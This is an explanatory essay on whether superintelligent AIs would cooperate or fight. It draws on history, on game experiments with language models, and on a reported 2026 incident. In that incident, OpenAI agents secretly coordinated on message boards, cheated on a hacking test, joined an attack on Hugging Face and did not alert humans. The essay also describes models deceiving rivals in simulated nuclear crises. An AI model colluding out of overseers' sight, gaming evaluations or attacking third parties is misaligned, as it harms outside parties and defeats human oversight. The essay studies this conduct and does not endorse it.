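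Naam's argument is good evidence about what people do with concentrated power. Most of the dangers he fears come from human rulers, and spreading AI widely would make it harder for one ruler to control everyone. It is weaker evidence about AIs that nobody controls. A reader of his essay pointed out that diversity isn't automatically good, since nobody would feel safer in a world with many kinds of nuclear and biological weapons. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model could by itself pose a serious risk of extinction. Yudkowsky does believe this, so the two disagree mainly about how dangerous one AI would be, and we can't settle that from history before AI.

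History also gives mixed evidence about whether a balance of power lasts. Millidge (2026) expects coalitions of AIs to stop any single AI from dominating, as coalitions of states have done with powerful states. European states eventually united to defeat Napoleon, though several earlier coalitions had failed. But the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another and unified China in 221 BC. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by the political scientist William Wohlforth and his colleagues, examined eight international systems across more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance.

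### The 2025 debate between Yudkowsky and Miller

In September 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published a four-hour discussion between Yudkowsky and Miller, moderated by Peterson. The institute's summary in *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* says that Yudkowsky warned of catastrophe if people fail to control advanced AI, while Miller wanted to spread power out and preserve human institutions. A longer description in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* adds that Yudkowsky called for an international treaty banning the building of superintelligence. Miller argued that such a pause would make a singleton more likely, which he considers the greatest danger.

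This could happen in several ways. A treaty might stop every open project but miss a secret one, which would then have no competitors. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so the first developer to break the treaty could make a larger leap. The treaty would also need an authority strong enough to inspect every large data centre, and that authority could abuse its power.

Each of these is a reason to write the treaty carefully, and the last two problems get worse the longer it lasts. But without a treaty, the first superintelligence might stop all the others, so leaving the race open does not guarantee many AIs either. Yudkowsky expects people to die whether there is one superintelligence or twenty, so a higher chance of a singleton matters little to him compared with the delay a treaty would bring. Miller sees that higher chance as the treaty's main drawback.

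The published list of topics gives about half an hour to whether coalitions of AIs would exclude humans and what leverage people would have. It also pairs seL4, Miller's favourite example, with Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. Mathematicians have proved that seL4's code enforces its rules, but the proof assumes that the hardware works as specified. Rowhammer breaks that assumption, and a superintelligence might find many faults like it.

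### Attacking a rival before it catches up

Miller and his co-authors also object to singletons because, if one country or AI seems about to take over the world, its rivals have a reason to destroy it first. A nuclear-armed government that expected its enemy to have a superintelligence next year might attack even if a superintelligence were impossible to build.

The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks that fear of decline has caused most major wars in modern history. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that Germany's leaders brought about the First World War because they expected Russia to overtake them. Germany had the strongest army in Europe in 1914, but Russia had far more people and was industrialising quickly. A Russian programme due for completion in 1917 would have enlarged the peacetime army by about 40%, and new railways would have carried it to the German border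 much faster. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready. In spring 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning.

Many historians reject part of this account. Some think Germany was gambling on a small war in the Balkans and expected Russia to back down, and others divide the blame among several governments. But even a weaker version of it poses a problem for Yudkowsky's premise that agents who foresee the waste of war will avoid it. Days before the fighting began, Moltke wrote that a general war would ruin European civilisation for decades, yet he still wanted to fight sooner rather than later.

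Superintelligences could face the same shift in power. Unlike Russia, an AI might be able to bind itself to peace, and it would also forecast better than Germany's leaders did. They may have exaggerated the Russian threat, since Russia collapsed into revolution in the year they feared, though the war did much to cause that. But Germany had about three years to look for another solution, while an AI whose rival was about to open a new data centre might have a week.

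Decline does not always lead to war. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century, and Britain gave way in one dispute after another, including those over the Venezuelan border and the Panama Canal. Britain could do so safely because a stronger America was unlikely to invade it. A declining superintelligence could likewise accept its position if it expected to survive with most of what it had, but not if its rival might one day delete it.

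The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's atomic programme before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, also favoured attacking the Soviet Union early, but President Truman never ordered an attack.

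One reason was that it might not have worked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, almost four years later than the actual date.

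These obstacles could protect AIs too. The leading AI might lack the means to destroy a rival with hidden copies, or might not know how quickly the rival was growing. But the United States needed years to build its bombs and the aircraft to carry them, while an AI that discovered a new weapon might copy it millions of times in a few weeks. Many American officials also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong and that voters would not accept it. A superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would have neither reason to hold back.

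The two cases therefore support different conclusions, and they are a small part of the historical record. Historians write more about power shifts that ended in war than about the many that ended peacefully, so a count of famous wars would make preventive attacks look more common than they are.

### Peace through mutual deterrence

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other once both had nuclear weapons. This is the strongest historical evidence that rivals can keep the peace without trust. Each government needed only to know that enough of the other's missiles would survive a first strike to destroy it in return.

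To preserve the balance between them, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, so that neither could hope to attack and then block the retaliation. Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that the United States at some points designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. Two superintelligences could make a similar agreement, for example to leave each other's backup copies alone.

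The Cold War peace was less secure than it looked. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire and another officer talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AIs might make fewer mistakes than human officers, but if copies of one model filled every post, they would probably all make the same mistakes.

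A small annual risk also adds up over time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail. If the risk of failure were 1% a year, deterrence would have about a two-thirds chance of lasting from 1949 to 1991, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. AIs that planned for billions of years would need either a much lower risk or a way to replace deterrence with something permanent, such as a merger.

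Deterrence also did little for people whom neither side had promised to protect. The superpowers didn't attack each other's cities, but they supported opposite sides in Korea and Vietnam, where millions died. West Germany and Japan were much safer because the United States treated an attack on them as an attack on itself. By analogy, a balance among superintelligences would protect humans if at least one strong AI cared enough about them to threaten retaliation on their behalf and the others believed the threat.

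### Rivals who divided other people's land

Colonial history is closer to the situation Yudkowsky describes, with several strong powers and a much weaker population. European countries were often enemies, but they still reached agreements about land that belonged to other peoples.

At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them African, settled rules for claiming territory on the African coast. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914. In 1898 French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan, and the two countries came close to war. France withdrew, and within six months the two countries had agreed on a boundary between their zones. Ten years after that, they were effectively allies, though they had no formal alliance.

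The partition of Poland is an even clearer case. Austria and Prussia had fought three wars over the province of Silesia between 1740 and 1763, and in 1772 Austria and Russia seemed likely to fight over Russian gains from the Ottoman Empire. Frederick the Great of Prussia helped to arrange a settlement in which all three took a piece of Poland. This preserved the balance of power among them, but Poland lost the rest of its territory in further partitions in 1793 and 1795.

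But rivalry sometimes protected weaker peoples. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made treaties with both France and England in 1701. For about half a century they kept much of their independence, since each empire feared that they would join the other. When Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, the Haudenosaunee lost most of this leverage, and the British commander soon cut back the gifts that Europeans had given them to keep their friendship. Siam, now Thailand, survived between British Burma and French Indochina partly because both empires wanted a buffer.

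| Case | Relations between the strong powers | Outcome for the weaker people |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1772–95 | Avoided war by sharing Polish land | Lost the whole country |
| Africa, 1884–1914 | Mostly peaceful, with some crises | Lost about 90% of the continent |
| Haudenosaunee, 1701–60 | Fought several wars | Kept much of their independence |
| Siam, 1893–1909 | Tense but peaceful | Stayed independent, lost outlying land |

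These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that strong rivals can settle at the expense of the weak even when they distrust each other, but they do not show that such settlements last. The powers that divided Africa went to war in 1914, including in Africa, where well over 100,000 African porters and soldiers died. A peace among AIs that excludes humans could also break down later, and humans could be harmed in the fighting.

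These cases also show what a weak people needs to benefit from rivalry. The Haudenosaunee had warriors and knew the country, and Siam occupied land that neither empire wanted the other to have. Each also had time to negotiate with both sides. Humans would have comparable advantages only while AIs still depended on power stations and factories that people ran.

In other ways humans would be worse off than colonised peoples. Europeans usually wanted their subjects' labour and taxes, which gave them a reason to keep most of them alive. Colonised peoples were also as intelligent as their rulers, so they could learn to use the same weapons and political ideas. Most of the colonies won independence within about thirty years of the Second World War. Ethiopia had already kept its independence in 1896 by using modern rifles, some of them supplied by Italy, to defeat an Italian army. Humans could not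 expect to catch up with superintelligences in this way.

### Governments that might attack AI projects

Before any superintelligence has to choose between striking and waiting, human governments may face the same choice. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and escalating to bombing data centres if necessary. Each country would know this and so would hold back.

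Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. A cyberattack might not destroy the project, and the leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to risk nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless. Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes fit this pattern. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

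They think the danger would rise sharply if one country's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries might each expect to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and a race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war. This partly supports the warning in *Gaming the Future* that belief in a coming singleton could provoke an attack, but the belief would have to be strong and widely shared among people who are now sceptical.

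Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. They see two main difficulties. Once a country has become far more powerful, the rewards for breaking an earlier promise could exceed any penalty. The leaders who made the promise may also be replaced, or may change their minds when they find that nobody can stop them.

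The promise doesn't have to be perfect, because the other countries would be uncertain about much else. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy China's government. The overall danger is 12.5%. If American safeguards reduced the last probability to 10%, the overall danger would fall to 2.5%, which might be too low to justify a nuclear war.

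The problem of growing power applies fully to AIs. The problem of changing leaders might be less serious, since an AI could keep the same goals for longer than any government stays in office. But developers retrain their AIs often, and an AI that rewrites itself might change in ways it did not intend. Uncertainty also helps governments here, and superintelligences would have much less of it. If A and B both knew that a decisive advantage was possible and that B would have one next month, a partial reassurance from B would not be enough.

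Governments, unlike AIs, have populations and cities that they cannot hide or copy, so nuclear threats are unusually effective against them. Their caution is therefore weak evidence that superintelligences would be cautious. Government caution matters more for its effect on how many superintelligences there will be. If governments deterred each other from racing ahead, several countries might reach superintelligence at about the same time. If one government destroyed its rivals' data centres, the next superintelligence might have no equal to bargain with or fear.

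## How present AI systems treat one another

The historical cases all concern people, who may be a poor guide to AIs. Today's language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fall far short of superintelligence, but researchers can set them against each other in games and read much of their reasoning. Some models work as agents, meaning they can run programs and work on a task by themselves for hours or days. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI started working together without permission and left a long record of how they did it.

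If models cooperated more as they became more capable, that would support Yudkowsky's prediction about superintelligences. Cooperation that comes from a developer's training or a user's instructions supports it much less, because different training or instructions could remove it.

### Models that read each other's programs

People designed the programs that read each other's code and provably cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand and write programs that play the prisoner's dilemma.

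The researchers tested models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated version of the game, in which the same two players meet many times. A model saw the code of one program and had to predict whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was right about 88% of the time. The weaker GPT-4o mini was right 49% of the time when it answered at once and 80% when it first reasoned step by step. When every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, o4-mini still scored 84%, so it was mostly following the logic of the programs. Newer models would probably do better.

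Even 88% accuracy might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose A cooperates when it predicts B will and defects otherwise, and its predictions are right 88% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, B averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 by cooperating and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 by defecting. B does better by cooperating as long as A is right more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%. But nobody had written the 239 programs to fool a reader, and a hostile AI would try to fool one.

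In a second experiment, Kimi K2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, played both sides, so the players differed only in their instructions. Some were told only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped. Each side wrote a program, the two programs played ten rounds, and each side then saw the other's code and wrote a new program. A match had ten such cycles, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten matches for each pairing.

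The players mostly followed their instructions. Those told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often than other players did, and only they regularly used feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. Players of every kind generally did best against opponents told to cooperate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kind of player would spread if successful kinds became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. They also tried a game in which players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. In that game, the plain score-maximisers replaced both other kinds. The same model could therefore cooperate with other players or exploit them, depending on its instructions and the game. Because the experiment used one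 model, it can't show whether a stronger one would cooperate more.

The programs relied on their opponent's code most in the first cycle. After that they mostly reacted to how the opponent had played, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat works only between players who keep meeting, so an AI deciding whether to destroy its rival could not rely on it.

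Agents that can see how their opponents make decisions do not always cooperate, either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which such agents learned by trial and error and failed to settle on cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents a similar method in which models interpret each other's programs, and adds a way to improve the programs through written feedback. Such training might make cooperation more or less common, depending on what the feedback rewards.

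### Rival leaders in a nuclear crisis

In 2024, several language models tended to escalate in simple simulated conflicts, and they were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now obsolete. In a newer and longer experiment, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026).

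Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would actually do. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

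Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. In the table, the wins exclude games between copies, but the last column includes them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
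|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained, and its opponents learned to ignore it. In games with a known final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In one of these games it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

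A player has less reason to protect its reputation when there is no next turn. A superintelligence that could destroy its rival in one strike would be in a similar position. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

The models also misled each other. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when little was at stake, but it usually went further than announced once the conflict turned nuclear. In another game, Claude was far ahead one turn before the end and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. The models were generally good at predicting each other, but they still had trouble with private information about a rival's resolve, which is one of Fearon's causes of war.

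The models were not peaceful when they played against copies of themselves. On the sixth turn of its game against itself, Claude threatened a strategic nuclear strike, although it had just noted that it might be underestimating the risks. Neither side made a concession in any of the three games between copies. If each side had known that it faced a copy, it could have guessed that its opponent would reason as it did. But the copies had different countries to defend, and those roles seem to have mattered more than the fact that they were the same model.

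All this is stronger evidence about how models play hostile leaders than about what they would do on their own behalf. Payne's instructions cast them as rivals, and gave one of the two states a risk-taking leader. The models could give in, but they could not inspect each other or make a binding agreement to divide the disputed territory. Every game also produced a winner, so the games were a poor test of whether two AIs would rather share. The destruction was imaginary, and the models lost nothing they cared about.

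The results do not show that greater capability makes models more peaceful or more warlike, since Payne's three models belong to roughly the same generation. In an earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's models cooperated even when others exploited them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. Payne found strikingly similar patterns in the newer models, which suggests that a developer's training shapes a model's style of play more than a single step up in ability.

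### Do models help each other by default?

Sean Goedecke argued in a 2026 blog post that current models do not cooperate by default. He points out that AI agents can write brutal instructions for their assistants, which are often copies of the same model. He thinks greater intelligence will not make cooperation the default, because people and AIs betray each other when the incentives favour it, and a clever agent may see the advantages of betrayal sooner.

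Goedecke sees only two ways to avoid this problem. Either there is a single very powerful agent, or all copies of a model regard themselves as one being and cannot imagine having separate goals. He doubts that developers are heading towards either. The hardware that trains a large model can run thousands of copies of it, so there will be many agents. Developers make each copy better at its own task, and when copies work together, one usually gives the others orders. He also worries that copies with a shared identity would be easy to trick, since an outsider could pose as another copy and tell them what they already believed.

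This does not rule out the cooperation that Yudkowsky predicts, because that cooperation does not depend on the AIs caring about one another. Goedecke's argument challenges Yudkowsky's only if the AIs cannot make binding deals, and Goedecke does not discuss how they might make them.

Goedecke's main example is a line from the reasoning of an OpenAI agent during the events of 2026: "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit." The agent then reasoned that helping might free somebody to find a method that everyone could use. Goedecke concludes that it helped for its own sake. The much larger record of what the agents did that summer is more mixed.

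### The agents that found each other

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult test of hacking skills. It meant to keep them apart, but many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and some of these found a place to leave messages while looking for a way to cheat. Within a week about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to try to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

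METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the dangers of AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced who had written to whom and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. They relied heavily on AI for the analysis, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The model's analysis contained errors and often reflected the agents' point of view, so it may have made them look better organised or better intentioned than they were.

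About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype never intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents expressed delight at finding each other, and more than 50 were posting within a few hours.

This was not the first such group. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counts three in succession, starting in May. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and the agents it started the next day soon built new ones. The agent that founded the main board did not know others had already set one up elsewhere. Later, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Copies of one model evidently tend to find the same solutions, which makes it easier for them to cooperate, but this does not show that AIs that are not copies of one another would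 manage it too.

### Leaders and disputes

The founder of the main board was running out of its computation budget. When a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, the founder sent it notes on everything the group had learned. The successor decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments, parts of which other agents passed on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

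Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy, but the successor gave only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents took charge and divided up the work. Agents could ignore assignments, and they seem to have followed the leaders mainly because the leaders had useful information and plenty of time left.

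The agents developed rules for sharing equipment. One agent would own a file, and others could ask for a hold or veto a change. In one case, an important file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write the file. The teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

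Other disputes went worse. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and none did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold, and suspected that a reckless or hostile agent was responsible. But an ethical objection did succeed when one agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent said this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea.

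Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. The agents responded with digital signatures. At least 19 published a key that others could use to check their messages, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. A signature proves only that a message comes from the holder of a certain key, and the agents could not check whether the holder could be trusted. They cooperated on a large scale with far less verification than Yudkowsky's argument requires, but they had much less to fear from one another.

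### Pressure and sacrifice

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left, or that believed they had already disqualified themselves by cheating, and urged them to volunteer. After one volunteer ran a risky experiment and never reported back, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter asked it to keep its promise, reminding it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent reasoned that fairness favoured taking part, though its gut was against throwing away its remaining time, and it appears to have gone ahead. Some agents refused to risk as much. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it on itself, but decided that the danger to its own task was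 too great and dismantled the experiment minutes before the end.

These sacrifices may have been less impressive than they look. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and that an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the experiment would lose 0.02 passes and gain 3, so the agent should volunteer if it cares about another agent's success even 1% as much as its own. Many volunteers reasoned this way, and one with a lot of time left decided to give it up because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

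Still, this requires some concern for others, and on Goedecke's reading the agents have none. Wijk and colleagues cite what looks like the same thought about helping a peer as an example of agents wanting to help the whole group. In a clearer example, several agents prepared messages that would reach the board only after they had shut down, when the information could no longer help them. The investigators also saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

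However, agents usually joined the attack to get information rather than to help others. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning a favour, and 25 mentioned an assignment (an agent could have several reasons). For most of them, working with the group was also a good way to pursue their own task.

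### Why they cooperated

OpenAI's training probably explains part of this. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the prototype "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". The agents may have treated requests from strangers on the board as ordinary instructions from colleagues. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate this. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, since the industry is building agents to do so. His company runs a site where people can add their agents to a group that shares a message board.

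Goedecke could therefore be right that models do not help each other by default, and the prototype could be an exception that OpenAI created. But developers want agents that work well in teams, so such exceptions may become normal.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) discusses the incident on the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It adopts Patel's picture of secret AI civilisations and describes agents that debated, put pressure on one another, "anointed leaders", and sacrificed themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar lesson in *Import AI 471* (2026). He was struck by how the agents communicated and by their selflessness, and wrote that he had become much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines.

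Others saw less solidarity. In a discussion of *No amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, written before the anniversary article, one commenter knew of no group dynamic behind the attack and thought each agent cared more about its goal than about obeying the law or avoiding damage. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, also attributes the attack to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This explains why agents tried to cheat, but not why some gave up their own chances for the others. The agents evidently influenced each other, since over 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in.

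The incident most strongly supports the part of Yudkowsky's argument about AIs excluding humans. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. But in all the records, the investigators found at most six cases of an agent considering alerting a human, and no agent did. Some decided that it was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. One agent refused to join the attack but did not report the others. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AIs will expose each other's plots, although OpenAI had not asked these agents to watch for misconduct.

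The incident is much weaker evidence for the prediction of peace, because the agents had little to fight over. No agent lost marks when another passed its test, so they could all succeed. Two superintelligences dividing the Sun's energy would each get less if the other got more. The agents of July 2026 also faced a common obstacle, and people with very different aims often work together until they overcome one.

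Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that AI agents may be forming tribes, not swarms. Human tribes are often loyal to their members and hostile to outsiders. If AIs are similar, copies of one model might cooperate closely with each other but come into conflict with other models. The few copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked with the prototype without obvious trouble, but both models came from OpenAI and had the same kind of task.

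### Conflicting goals and different makers

Each superintelligence would probably run many copies of itself, so the incident is better evidence about whether one AI's copies would cooperate than about how different AIs would treat each other. An AI whose copies share discoveries and sacrifice themselves for the group would be a more dangerous enemy in a war. It would also be a more reliable treaty partner, because a faction of its copies would be less likely to break the agreement.

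Payne's games had the opposite weakness. The players came from different companies, but they had conflicting aims only because the script assigned them. A model might refuse to surrender an imaginary province because leaders in books and films refuse, which would not show how it would pursue aims of its own. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing about war and bargaining, but a superintelligence might be shaped much less by human examples.

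Greater ability could make AI systems treat one another better or worse. Better forecasting might have prevented some of the misjudgements in the nuclear games. Better planning might have helped the agents at OpenAI avoid some of their quarrels, but it might also have helped them notice more chances to exploit their partners. No trend across these few models is clear enough to extend to far more capable systems.

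A more direct experiment would train models from several developers to pursue conflicting goals, then give them a resource to divide or fight over, such as computing time. Only some pairs would have tools for inspecting each other and making binding promises. Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models to see whether stronger ones found agreements that weaker ones missed. The models would have to believe that the resource was real. The experiment would be fairly safe with small models in a sealed network, but the risk would grow with more capable models, and the strongest would give the most informative results.
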